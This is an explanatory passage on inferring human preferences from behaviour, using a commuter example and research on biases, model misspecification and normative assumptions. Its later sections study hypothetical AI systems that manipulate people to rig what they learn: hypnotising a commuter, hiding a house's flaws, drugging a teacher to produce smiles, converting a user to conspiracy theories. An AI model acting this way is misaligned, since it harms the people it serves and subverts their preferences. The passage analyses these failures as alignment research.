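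The researchers then asked people to interpret the same journeys. In one experiment, 120 people who had already seen evidence that the agent preferred the café rated several explanations of each route. They rated giving in to temptation highest for the short route and avoiding temptation highest for the long one. In another, 31 people explained one route and 40 explained the other in their own words, knowing nothing about the agent's preferences. For both routes, the three most common kinds of explanation were also the three that scored highest in the model. Time inconsistency ranked behind false beliefs and simple preferences, perhaps because, in the model, it can explain these routes only for a narrow range of utilities.

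In the last experiment, 50 people saw the agent eat doughnuts twice and visit the café once. Of them, 54 per cent concluded that it preferred the café, close to the model's probability of 0.59. The margin of error is 7 percentage points, so we can't be sure that most people would agree. Still, people who only counted meals would have favoured the doughnut shop. The comparison shows that the method interprets behaviour much as people do, but it can't test whether those interpretations are correct, because there was no true preference to infer. Evans and colleagues say that the field needs another standard.

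The observer's estimate of a preference depends on which explanations he considers. Take Record B, in which the commuter boards the train after a warning and drives without one. Suppose the observer considers two explanations equally likely before seeing the record. Either the car never comes to mind after a warning, or she takes warnings as good news, with u(ℓ) = 1/ℓ. Both imply that v, the value of driving, is above 0.8, so he can conclude this without knowing which is true. His mean for v is 0.89. Now suppose he adds a third explanation with the same prior probability: on the second morning a neighbour told her about a broken signal, as in the earlier example. That explanation requires v to be between 0.2 and 0.308. His mean drops to 0.75, and he now assigns a 22 per cent chance to her disliking driving. Nothing in the record would have alerted him to this possibility if he hadn't thought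 of the neighbour.

### A planner learned from data

Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to avoid listing biases in advance. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, so that it could learn whatever biases the data contained. They assumed that a person uses the same planner for many tasks, and added one of two further assumptions.

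In one version, the observer knows the rewards for some of the tasks. He trains the planner on those, then holds it fixed while he infers the rewards for the rest. This avoids the degenerate pairs, because a planner that ignores rewards couldn't explain why the person behaves differently when her reward changes. But it works only if she adopts the rewards she is given and has the same biases when she pursues her own.

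In the other version, the observer knows no rewards and assumes the person is close to rational. He starts with a network that plans well, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together until they fit her behaviour. Many pairs of planner and rewards would fit equally well, so he relies on the starting point to reach a sensible one.

In tests on simulated people with known biases, learning the planner gave better estimates of the rewards than assuming the wrong bias. However, a neural network only approximates planning, and the researchers lost more accuracy by replacing an exact planner with a network than they gained by learning the bias. They concluded that, for now, a method should combine learning from data with existing knowledge of human biases.

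### Relaxing one assumption at a time

Work published in 2026 mostly keeps part of the usual decision rule and loosens the rest. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that people plan over the whole future. They assume that a person adds up rewards over a limited number of steps, which depends on her situation, and has only a rough estimate of what comes after. Their method trains several planners that share one reward function but look different distances ahead, then learns how much weight to give each planner in each situation.

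They tested it on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. In trials not used to fit the method, it correctly predicted which of five actions the person would take next 64.7 per cent of the time on the road and 71.8 per cent on the highway. A standard method that assumes unlimited foresight was right 54.9 and 62.9 per cent of the time. Measures based on the inferred planning depth correlated with participants' reports of anxiety and impulsiveness. The reward function, which represents what people want, was consistent with the one the standard method learned, so the better predictions seem to come from a better account of how people plan.

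People may also be learning what they like while someone watches them. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a person who tries many kinds of film before discovering that she enjoys thrillers. Treating her early choices as near-optimal would be a mistake. The paper considers two assumptions about how such a person's choices improve.

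A **no-regret** learner's average loss per decision, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. An observer can follow her by guessing each time that her previous action is the best one. His losses are then the same as hers, one step late, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, his total loss is at most 1 more than hers. But no method can guarantee that he learns how much she likes each option. If the commuter has just moved to the area and settles on driving every day, he knows that she prefers the car, but not whether the train is slightly worse for her or much worse.

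The observer can learn more from a person whose estimates of the rewards approach the truth but whose choices remain Boltzmann-rational, meaning that she still sometimes takes worse options, but less often the worse they are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer who knows her noise parameter and the total of the rewards can estimate each reward from how often she takes each action, with an average error that shrinks towards zero. They leave open whether similar guarantees hold for some other measures of error. A commuter who never discovers that driving suits her better satisfies neither assumption, since both require her mistakes to diminish over time.

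In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) set a limit, ε, on how much each person's behaviour loses compared with the best possible behaviour, but make no assumption about how her mistakes arise. For a group of people with the same preferences, they keep only the reward functions under which every person stays within her limit.

Applying this to single mornings gives a new reading of Record B. After the warning the train is worth 0.308, so the commuter's loss from taking it is at most ε only if v is at most 0.308 + ε. The loss from driving without a warning is at most ε only if v is at least 0.8 − ε. With ε = 0.3, v must be between 0.5 and 0.608. If ε is below 0.246, no v meets both conditions.

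Adding people never enlarges the set of surviving reward functions, and is guaranteed to shrink it if a new person does things that nobody else has done and her declared limit is small enough. The paper also proves two guarantees that need no expert. The first applies when some mixture of the imperfect people's behaviour comes close to ideal. The second requires only that every seriously wrong reward function be ruled out by at least one person's behaviour. Methods that assume noisy choice or rank people by skill can stay wrong by a fixed amount on the same data, partly because they tend to give high rewards to whatever people do often.

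ε is hard to choose. Suppose v is really 0.9 and the car never comes to the commuter's mind after a warning. She then loses 0.59 by taking the train, and an observer who set ε to 0.3 would infer a narrow range for v, from 0.5 to 0.608, which excludes the true value. To choose ε properly, he must already know roughly how badly she does by her own standards. A reward function that gives everything the same value also passes every test, since nobody can lose anything under it. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues therefore need further constraints to rule it out.

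### Evidence from inside the decision process

If two accounts of a person predict the same actions, an observer could try to find out which computation the person's brain performs. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, and two algorithms that produce the same play from opposite preferences.

The numbers in this example are added here for illustration. If Alice stays in the hand, she gains 80 if she wins and loses 20 if she doesn't, so she breaks even with a 20 per cent chance of winning. She stays in when her true chance is 10 per cent and folds when it is 30 per cent. Two algorithms could produce this behaviour. In the first, Alice wants money but misjudges the cards, taking the weak hand to have a 30 per cent chance and the strong one a 10 per cent chance. In the second, she judges both hands correctly but wants her opponent, perhaps a friend, to win. A helper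 should correct Alice in the first case but not in the second.

Alice plays the same way whether she loves money or is generous, but the two algorithms contain different numbers. With the weak hand, the money-loving Alice calculates an expected gain of 10 and picks the action with the higher number, while the generous Alice calculates an expected loss of 10 and welcomes it. So an observer who could read her thoughts might seem able to tell which preference she has.

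He would first have to know what the numbers stand for. Suppose he finds a quantity in her brain that equals 10 for the weak hand and −10 for the strong one, and sees that she stays in when it is positive. He could label it "expected winnings", which would make her greedy and confused, or "expected losses", which would make her generous and accurate. The same brain activity supports both labels. This is the **symbol-grounding problem** of explaining what makes an internal symbol refer to one thing in the world and not another.

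If a quantity stands for whatever it usually tracks, a person can never be consistently wrong about anything, because a belief that was always mistaken would count as a correct belief about something else. This quantity goes up when her chance of winning goes down, so under that rule it would stand for losses, even if it were a mistaken belief about winning. The observer could look for further clues, such as whether the quantity also rises when she collects her winnings or hears the word "win". These would narrow the plausible labels, but he would still need to decide which clues matter most when they conflict.

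### When the assumed model is wrong

The earlier simulations of inattentive drivers and overlooked routes showed what happens under particular wrong models. Skalse and Abate ask more generally which errors an observer can afford. Suppose he uses an explanation map μ, while the person actually follows a different map, ν. His model is **robust to misspecification** with ν if it meets these conditions:

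- every policy that ν can produce is one that μ can also produce;
- whenever μ(r₁) = ν(r₂), the reward functions r₁ and r₂ are equivalent;
- any two reward functions that give the same policy under μ are equivalent.

In the middle condition, r₂ is what the person wants and r₁ is what the observer concludes. "Equivalent" can mean that both reward functions have the same best policies, or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

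By this test, a model of perfectly optimal choice tolerates no error, according to Skalse and Abate's earlier *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). If a person ever acts against her own interests, an observer who assumes she is perfect will pick a reward function that makes that action best. The Boltzmann model tolerates much more error. An observer using it will find the best policy even if the person's choices follow a different formula, provided that the action she takes most often in each state is the best one. A third common model, maximal causal entropy, tolerates more error than the optimal model but less than the Boltzmann model.

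The commuter example shows what this tolerance covers. Suppose v is 0.9, there are no warnings, and she drives on 62 per cent of mornings because her noise parameter is 5. An observer who thinks it is 1 will infer that v is 1.3. He is right that the car is the better choice on such mornings, but he will also conclude that no train could be punctual enough for her. In fact, she would prefer a train that was on time more than 90 per cent of the time. The guarantee applies only to the environment where he watched her, and it fails altogether for someone who gives in to doughnuts on 20 days out of 30.

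Errors about the discount factor or the effects of actions are more dangerous. Suppose the observer thinks the commuter's discount factor for the evening is 0.9, when it is really 0.5. She behaves the same way whether her rewards for driving in and driving home are x and y or x + 5 and y − 10, because the evening loss of 10 counts as 5. The observer therefore reaches the same conclusion in both cases. But by his discount factor, driving is worth 4 less in the second case, so for some values of x and y he will recommend the wrong thing in one of them. However small his error, some pair of reward functions causes this problem. If the true factor is 0.89, for example, it arises when the second pair of rewards is x + 890 and y − 1,000.

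Skalse and Abate prove such results for a wide class of models, including the standard ones. Their *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) also shows that many models can't guarantee a good inference after an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy. They conclude that reliable inference in the real world may be extremely hard to guarantee. But a guarantee has to cover every reward function, including one that assigns −1,000 to driving home. An observer who knows that the commuter's rewards lie between 0 and 1 can rule that function out.

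Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that it is possible to construct small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But they also identify conditions they consider reasonable under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. Roughly, the person's choices must become steadily less probable as the assumed reward moves away from the one that fits best. Their experiments with simulated and human data support the theory.

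Both results are visible in the noise formula. With α = 5, if the commuter drives on 55 per cent of ordinary mornings when an accurate model would predict 50, the observer's estimate of v is off by only 0.04. With α = 0.1, her behaviour hardly responds to v, and the same discrepancy puts his estimate off by 2. Even when α is 5, small differences in how often she takes a rare action can change the estimate a lot. If she takes the train on one ordinary morning in a thousand, he estimates v at about 2.2, and if she takes it on one in a million, he estimates about 3.6, although the two policies differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

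Human biases can seriously mislead an observer, even though they are not designed to. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with systematic biases and found that an observer who treated them as merely noisy was much worse at inferring their preferences than one who modelled the bias. Sometimes the first observer would have done better to ignore their behaviour and keep his prior.

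A biased person can reveal more about her preferences than a rational one if the observer knows her bias. In one example, two rewards lie near a hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her behaviour doesn't show which one that is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she values more, which reveals her preference. Observers who had the type of bias right could often still infer preferences well, even when they were wrong about its strength.

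### Fitting the noise level

An observer who doesn't know the type of bias can at least estimate how noisy a person is. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) studies robots that learn from several types of feedback. A person can demonstrate a task, choose the better of two attempts or press a button to stop the robot. Researchers often assume the same α for all of these, although steering a robot may be much harder than comparing two videos. Ghosal and colleagues instead gave people known rewards to pursue, measured α for each type of feedback, and used those values to infer unknown rewards.

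They found that assuming too much rationality does far more harm than assuming too little. Suppose the commuter's v is 0.5 and, on a morning without a warning, she drives by mistake. With α = 1, that drive multiplies the odds of v being 1 rather than 0.5 by about 1.3. With α = 10, it multiplies them by almost 19, because an observer who assumes a high α treats every slip as a considered decision. Assuming a low α makes him more cautious, and if she never slips, the true reward function is still among those that fit best.

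Fitting α also helped with some simulated people who were biased in ways the Boltzmann formula doesn't describe, such as those who thought too little about the future, but often much less than using the correct model of the bias. It didn't help with optimists, who overrated the chance of good outcomes. The best α for an optimist depended on what she wanted, so a value measured on one task didn't suit the next. For some strengths of optimism, no reward function combined with noise could reproduce an optimist's behaviour well.

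The noise level also affects what a robot should ask. Demonstrations were the most informative type of feedback from people who were close to rational, but comparisons were better for very noisy people. A noisy person giving a demonstration can do many things that reveal nothing, while a well-chosen comparison has only two possible answers, both informative. In a study with seven people, who gave demonstrations using slippery controls, a fitted α improved what the robot learned from demonstrations and was no worse for comparisons. It helped especially when the robot could choose which type of feedback to request. The sample is small, though, and measuring α requires the person to pursue a reward that someone else has chosen, which may not be possible outside an experiment.

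### Which assumptions are normative

These experiments can measure mistakes because the researchers chose the reward function in advance. Nobody can check a model against the real commuter's reward function, so even the claim that an observer's model of her is wrong may depend on a normative assumption that observation can't supply. Most of the methods above combine normative assumptions with factual ones.

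We can test whether an assumption is factual or normative by asking whether two observers could agree on everything the commuter would do, in every situation, and still disagree about the assumption. If they disagree about whether she saw the warning, or whether she trusts the colleague to take the car, they can expect different behaviour in some situation and look for it, so these assumptions are factual. The shape of the Boltzmann formula is also a factual assumption, because observing her on enough mornings could refute it. But observers who accept the formula can still disagree about whether α is positive, which is a normative assumption, because reversing the signs of both α and her rewards leaves every prediction the same.

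The list of biases used by Evans and colleagues contains a similar mixture. Whether someone plans to eat at the café and then gives in to doughnuts is a matter of fact. But an observer who says that she prefers the café must also treat her plan as a better guide to her preferences than what she wants with the doughnuts in front of her. Another observer could use the same equations and say that she prefers the café from a distance and doughnuts close up, and that she is making no mistake.

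For a learned planner, assuming that the person is close to rational serves the same purpose as assuming a positive α. Brain scans could show which quantities Alice computes, but they could not settle whether to call one of them a mistaken hope of winning or an accurate expectation of losing.

People make such judgements about each other every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as evidence that people share normative assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. But the judges who saw two doughnut meals and one visit to the café split 54 to 46 over what the diner preferred. Some may have disagreed about facts, such as how erratic the diner was, and others about whether giving in to temptation counts as a mistake.

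## When the AI's actions change the behaviour it learns from

Unlike the onlooker at the station, who has mostly just watched, an AI system that acts on its inferences changes what the person does next and then learns from that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this may already happen with manipulative advertisements, when a system pushes a product on people and then infers from their purchases that they really like it.

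### Historical priors and overwriting

Armstrong's *Model of human (ir)rationality* includes two properties that matter only when the AI can act. A prior over preferences, P_R, is **historical** if it doesn't depend on anything the AI does. What the person wants is then a fact for the AI to discover. An action **overwrites** the reward if, after the AI takes it, the explanation map μ returns the same policy for every reward function, but P_R is still broad. Armstrong doesn't fully define "broad", but a prior that gives some probability to both a reward function and its opposite is broad enough.

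Suppose an AI assistant remotely locks the commuter's car on a morning with a warning, when the train is worth 0.308 to her. She takes the train whatever v is, as she does when the car never comes to mind, so the assistant learns nothing about v. She may also be worse off. She loses 0.59 if v is 0.9, and 0.24 on average over all values of v between 0 and 1. If the assistant ignores that it locked the car, it will treat the journey as a free choice and lower its mean for v from 0.5 to 0.154, which gives it a reason to lock the car again.

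Locking a car doesn't change how much she likes driving, so the assistant's prior can be historical throughout. A historical prior therefore doesn't prevent overwriting. Without one, the AI can also affect the preferences it is supposed to discover. Suppose the designers tell the assistant to treat whatever she says on Friday as her preference. The assistant can then partly choose her answer by asking just after a traffic jam or just after a late train.

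### Overriding defined by regret

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann use planner-reward pairs to describe stronger interference, such as propaganda, drugs or brain surgery. They add a yes-or-no variable to every state, which never changes and affects only the person's policy. If it is "no", she follows her ordinary policy, which they assume is best for her ordinary reward function, r. If it is "yes", she does whatever is best for another reward function, r′. The AI decides once, at the start, whether to leave her alone or to override her and choose r′.

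Suppose there are no warnings, the train is worth 0.8 and v is 0.9, so the commuter normally drives. The AI can hypnotise her into acting like someone who loves trains. Three compatible pairs explain what she does with and without hypnosis:

- She is rational in both conditions, and her reward function has two parts, r without hypnosis and r′ with it. The hypnotised commuter truly prefers the train.
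- She has the same two-part reward function, but hypnosis has stopped her choosing rationally. By coincidence, it makes her do exactly what r′ recommends.
- Her reward function is r in both conditions, and hypnosis has forced her to act against it.

She can't be rational and have the reward function r in both conditions, because then she would still drive under hypnosis.

Most people would choose the third explanation, and Armstrong and Mindermann use regret to make it precise. Given a compatible pair, an action overrides the person's reward function if it puts her in a situation where her policy has high regret under that reward function. Under r, the commuter loses nothing if the AI leaves her alone and 0.1 every morning if it hypnotises her. Under the two-part reward function, the hypnotised commuter is getting exactly what she wants. Her behaviour fits both accounts, so the AI can't tell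 from it whether it has overridden her reward function.

An AI that is almost sure of r can still gain by overriding it. Let ε be the small probability it gives to the two-part reward function. If the AI leaves her alone, she gets V(r), the most that anyone could get by r, whichever account is right. If it overrides her, the expected reward is

ε × V(r′) + (1 − ε) × V(r, π′)

Here V(r′) is the highest value she could achieve under r′, π′ is the policy she follows under hypnosis, and V(r, π′) is the value of that policy under r. The AI could always choose r′ = r and lose nothing, so its best override is at least as good as leaving her alone. It does better if it can find an r′ that is easy to satisfy and whose policy loses little value under r.

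Suppose v is 0.805, just above the value of the train, and r′ gives 1 for every train journey. With ε = 0.05, the expected reward from hypnosis is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.81, so the AI will put her on the train every day, although it is 95 per cent sure that she would rather drive. The AI can also increase its expected reward without changing what she does. If v is 0.9 and hypnosis makes her value driving at 1, she still drives, but the expected reward rises from 0.9 to 0.9 + 0.1ε for any ε above zero.

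Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of God's existence justifies belief if the reward is large enough. An AI that assigned zero probability to preferences created by hypnosis would have no such motive, but it would need a normative assumption to rule them out.

The definition has an awkward consequence when the person isn't already rational. It has no natural default, so it compares each action with the best the AI could do, which includes making her perfectly rational. Suppose v is 0.9 and habit makes the commuter take the train after every warning. Leaving her alone makes her 0.59 worse off each time. Under the definition, an AI that leaves her alone is therefore overriding her reward function, but one that hypnotises her into maximising r perfectly is not. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism doesn't yet capture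 mental integrity or self-determination. Milli and colleagues had argued that a robot serving an irrational person shouldn't obey her blindly, and Armstrong and Mindermann add that the robot that served her preferences best would take control away from her.

### The manipulative house

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016), describes a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but the robot doesn't know at first what that reward is. The robot learns it by assuming that the human plays optimally, so systematic mistakes by the human can mislead it badly.

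Suppose an AI builds houses, and the owner approves each one or tears it down. If the AI builds openly, the house is flawless 80 per cent of the time and the owner can see any flaws. The AI can also build manipulatively, which hides every flaw. It initially assigns equal probability to the owner liking and disliking being manipulated.

| House | Reward if she dislikes manipulation | Reward if she likes it |
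|---|---|---|
| Built openly, approved | 10 | 10 |
| Built manipulatively, approved | −100 | 11 |
| Either kind, torn down | 0 | 0 |

An open house is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. The AI assumes that an owner who dislikes manipulation will tear down a manipulative house, so it expects only 0.5 × 11 = 5.5 from building one. But the owner's response will show whether she likes manipulation, and if she does, every later house can be worth 11 instead of 8. An AI that plans to build at least three houses therefore gets the highest expected value by making the first one manipulative.

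The owner can't see the flaws, so she approves the house. The AI had assumed that nobody who dislikes manipulation would approve it, so it becomes certain that she likes manipulation. It then counts a gain of 11 for each new house, while she loses 100. Even if the AI has good evidence that people are deceived by hidden flaws, under CIRL it still interprets her approval as the choice of a perfect player.

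An AI can also mislead itself by choosing which options to show. Suppose someone picks A over B, B over C and C over A, but picks C most often when offered all three. The AI knows that A is worth nothing to her and wants to find out whether she prefers B or C. Showing all three carries a small extra penalty, so it shows her only B and C. She picks B, and the AI never finds out that her choice depends on whether A is there.

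### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it. A learning process is **riggable** if the agent's policy can change the reward function that the agent learns on average. It is **uninfluenceable** if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so that the agent learns the reward function by finding out which environment it is in. Otherwise, the process is **influenceable**.

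In their main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is easier to succeed at, so it brings a reward of 10, while medicine brings 1.

| What the child knows about the parents | Riggable? | Influenceable? |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, and are equally likely to say either | no | no |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | no | yes |
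| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | yes | yes |

In the first case, asking either parent reveals the same fact. In the second, the chance of hearing "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the choice of parent doesn't change the average. But if the parents happen to disagree, that choice still decides the career. In the third, the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask.

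Rigging can make an agent do things that are bad by every reward function it might learn. If asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 for both bankers and doctors, the child in the third case still asks her, because it can then get 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 1 after asking the father. In a simulation where each step reduced the reward by 0.1, an agent that knew both parents would say "doctor" avoided asking either. Until it asked, its reward function was half banker and half doctor, so it went straight for the banker's money and scored 4.9 by that mixture. By the correct reward function it scored −0.1, when it could have scored 0.9.

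An unriggable process can still give an agent a bad incentive. Suppose an agent's goal is to win a game of chess, and a coin toss decides whether it plays white or black. Before the toss, the agent can change its goal to losing. The probability that its goal is a win for white is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will change its goal because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

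Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Conversely, if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable equivalent, which gives the same average reward function after every history and therefore the same best behaviour. This equivalent can look strange. For example, in the second case in the table, if both parents would say "banker", the equivalent process assigns the child one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward.

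They also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. The agent maximises the reward that someone would have written in an envelope in an hour's time if nobody had switched the agent on, rather than the reward that person actually writes. It can still tamper with the envelope, but it learns nothing from doing so about what the person would have written. The commuter's assistant could similarly aim for what she would have said on Friday without it. The designers would have to define the learning process carefully in advance, because a process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable.

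The person may need protection even when the learning is uninfluenceable. A comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong's introduction to the paper, describes an agent whose reward function is certain to be the amount its teacher smiles. The agent cannot change this, so the learning is uninfluenceable, but the agent has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that makes people smile.

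### Whether a Bayesian has a motive to manipulate

In *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, Armstrong calls the assumption that connects behaviour to preferences a "bridging law". Suppose an AI's bridging law is that people know their reward function and act on it with some noise. If the AI can predict that people who have had heroin will ask for more, it will conclude that they like heroin and that giving them heroin is an efficient way to satisfy them.

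Rohin Shah, first author of the study of learned planners, replied that deliberate rigging requires two systems. One estimates preferences by a fixed rule, and the other has more information about the world and acts to get a high score from the first. In CIRL, a single system both estimates preferences and acts. The true reward function stays the same throughout an episode, and the best policy maximises the reward expected under the prior. Such a policy must satisfy **conservation of expected evidence**, which means that the average of the beliefs the system might reach equals the belief it starts with.

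For example, the onlooker began with a probability of 0.308 that v was below 0.308. When he watches an exact Bayesian on a morning with a warning, this probability rises to 1 if she takes the train and falls to 0 if she drives. He expects her to take the train with probability 0.308, so the average is still 0.308. Shah accepted that a CIRL system could give someone heroin to see whether he liked it, misread the result and give him more. But it wouldn't do so to push its own estimate towards something easier to satisfy.

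Armstrong answered that the system doesn't need to treat any of this as rigging, because the same behaviour can be the best way to maximise a fixed but complicated reward function. One such function favours no heroin for people the AI asks first and heroin for people it drugs before asking. Shah agreed that a bad prior or updating rule could have terrible results, but said he had claimed only that the best policy wouldn't rig the learning relative to its prior. Armstrong agreed that there is no rigging if the prior and the updating concern things the AI truly can't influence.

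The manipulative house fits both positions. The AI thinks approval and rejection are equally likely, so by its own assumptions it is running a fair test. But anyone who knows that the owner can't see the flaws also knows that she will approve. If the AI knew this too, it would treat her predictable approval as proof that she likes manipulation, and wouldn't need the test. Shah's argument removes one motive for manipulation, but the owner still loses 100 on every house.

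### Preferences that really change

Shah's argument assumes a reward function that stays fixed for a whole episode, and a historical prior assumes one that the AI can't affect. But people's preferences can change, sometimes because of the AI. Armstrong imagines someone who feels sick at the thought of eating strawberries but would love them after a few tries. Most people would let an AI talk her into trying one but wouldn't let it give her heroin, even though she might also want more of that afterwards.

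*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process so that the AI's actions can change the person's reward function. In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Each showing is worth −100 under his original reward function, but 100 under the one he has once he believes the theories. An AI that maximises the sum of his rewards, each measured by the reward function he has at that moment, will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, since −100 + 100 + 100 is positive. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have a similar objective.

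The AI could instead judge everything by Bob's initial reward function, which it can't change. This protects him if he starts as a sceptic. If he starts as a believer, the AI will keep him one, and will convert him again if he changes his mind. Acting on even a sensible initial preference can turn out badly. Another character, Derek, dreams of being a poet but would hate the life. An AI that serves his original ambition will turn him into a poet and keep him one, even though he then loses 10 reward per step by the reward function he has as a poet.

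Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either risks harmful influence or is too cautious. An AI that looks only one step ahead can still learn to show clickbait. One that relies on the preferences people would have had without it can't help them develop better ones. The most careful objective permits a policy only if it does at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person might come to have. Suppose an assistant could put the commuter off driving, so that v fell from 0.9 to 0.3 and she took the train. On an ordinary morning, the train would be 0.5 better than driving under her new reward function but 0.1 worse under her old one, so the assistant would have to leave her alone. In Bob's case, the only policy this objective permits is doing nothing.

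They also show that a different story about the same numbers can make the AI's influence seem welcome, so the mathematics may not determine which objective is right. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count when someone changes.

Later work has not removed the need for that judgement. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that systems that hold people to their past preferences will fit them less and less well as society changes. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats alignment as the problem of controlling how preferences evolve, and proposes constraints that include a limit on the AI's influence. It presents these as one possible set, and says designers still need normative commitments about which changes are improvements. It also recommends stricter requirements for systems with more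 influence. An app that the commuter opens once to check a timetable could safely treat her preferences as fixed, while an assistant that plans her mornings for years would need a model of how it might be changing them.

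## Introspection and preferences about one's own reasoning

The commuter may notice her mistakes without anyone's help. If she is late several times in a month, she might decide that she has been paying too little attention to the warnings on her phone and resolve to take them more seriously. Her resolution expresses a **meta-preference**, a preference about what kind of reasoner or person to be. Armstrong's examples include wanting to be rational, wanting to be right and not wanting to be racist.

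The longer version of his definition allows for such changes. It adds the person's meta-preferences M, which are desirable properties of the person as a whole, and an introspection function I, which occasionally moves some feature of her closer to M. The prior P is ({A_i, f_i, u_i, r_i}, g, L, M, I)-**consistent** if her actions come from the same parts as before, together with the changes made by I.

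Armstrong deliberately left M and I vague, so an observer has to fill in many details before using them, including what M can be about. Wanting to take warnings seriously concerns u, the rule for revising beliefs, but wanting not to be racist could concern beliefs, feelings or actions. Whether someone who wants to be right succeeds also depends on the world, since a person can reason well and be unlucky. M might also cover rewards, as when a woman wishes she enjoyed driving, and introspection could then change v itself.

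The modeller also has to decide when the person introspects. A commuter who reflects only after arriving late will notice the accurate warnings of train delays that she ignored. She will seldom notice the false ones she believed, because on those mornings she drove and never found out that the train was on time. Her corrections could therefore lead her to overreact to warnings.

Finally, "closer to Bayes' rule" is ambiguous when one change affects several judgements. In the card experiments, the average participant treated a likelihood ratio of 9 as about 5.0 and a ratio of 1.1 as about 1.16. If such a person resolves to react more strongly to all evidence, she might treat the same ratios as 6.9 and 1.20. This moves her closer to Bayes' rule for strong evidence but further from it for weak evidence.

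### A commuter who corrects herself

The following version of M and I is an illustration and does not come from Armstrong. The commuter again updates by the power rule, u(ℓ) = ℓ^c. Her meta-preference is to take warnings exactly as seriously as they deserve, so M is c = 1. Each time she reflects, I moves her two-fifths of the remaining distance:

new c = c + 0.4(1 − c)

She starts at c = 0.5 and sees warnings with a likelihood ratio of 9.

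| Reflections | c | Warning treated as | Belief that the train will be punctual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.571 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 4.7 | 0.462 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 6.1 | 0.398 |
| 3 | 0.892 | 7.1 | 0.360 |

Suppose she takes the train after one warning, reflects once, and drives after the next. If the observer knows M and I, he can infer from the first choice that v is below 0.571 and from the second that it is above 0.462. His mean for v is then 0.517, and he learns far more than he could from either morning alone. Her reflection changed her beliefs by a known amount but left her preferences the same, so it helped him in the same way as the Mondays, when delays were more common.

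But he has to know what changed. Introspection could have made her think of the car for the first time, or she might have come to like driving more.

| What changed between the two warnings | Present value of driving, v |
|---|---|
| c rose from 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.462 to 0.571 |
| c rose from 0.5 by an unknown amount, to 1 at most | 0.308 to 0.571 |
| the car came to mind for the first time, with c still 0.5 | 0.571 to 1 |
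| v rose, with c still 0.5 | 0.571 to 1 |

These explanations lead to different advice. If the train has a 60 per cent chance of being punctual, a helper who believes either of the first two will send her by train, while one who believes either of the last two will probably send her by car. Watching her on a morning without a warning may help, because the train is then worth 0.8. If she drives, the first two explanations are wrong, but if she takes the train, all four are still possible.

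Adding M and I can't by itself narrow the observer's conclusions. If I leaves every feature of the person unchanged, the definition with M and I reduces to the one without them, so it fits at least as much behaviour. It may not fit any more, because Armstrong's third form of u can already depend on the person's history. For example, u could raise c from 0.5 to 0.7 on a particular date without any reflection.

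M adds a claim about which way of reasoning the person endorses. If the commuter wants to take warnings seriously, staying with the train on the first morning was a mistake. If she wants to stop letting her phone worry her, her stronger reaction on the second morning was a lapse. An observer can't tell from her journeys which of these she wants, so a claim about M can be a normative assumption. Supporting it takes further evidence, such as what she says when someone shows her what she did.

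### Whether people correct choices that break a rule

An observer could show the commuter Record B, in which she took the train after a warning and drove without one, and ask whether she would change either choice. Suppose she reasons as an exact Bayesian once she sees the two mornings side by side. If she says she should have driven after the warning, v is above 0.8. If she says she should have taken the train on the ordinary morning, v is below 0.308. If she keeps both choices, the observer would have to look for a reason he had missed.

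Decision theorists have tried this on people, including one another. In 1952 the economist Maurice Allais gave the statistician Leonard Savage a pair of problems, and Savage's answers broke a rule of his own theory. He reconsidered, changed his mind and concluded that he had corrected an error. The table shows two problems of the same kind, with invented prizes in euros. A random draw picks one of 100 tickets.

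| | Tickets 1–5 | Tickets 6–25 | Tickets 26–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, safe | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Problem 1, risky | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| Problem 2, safe | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Problem 2, risky | 0 | 15 | 0 |

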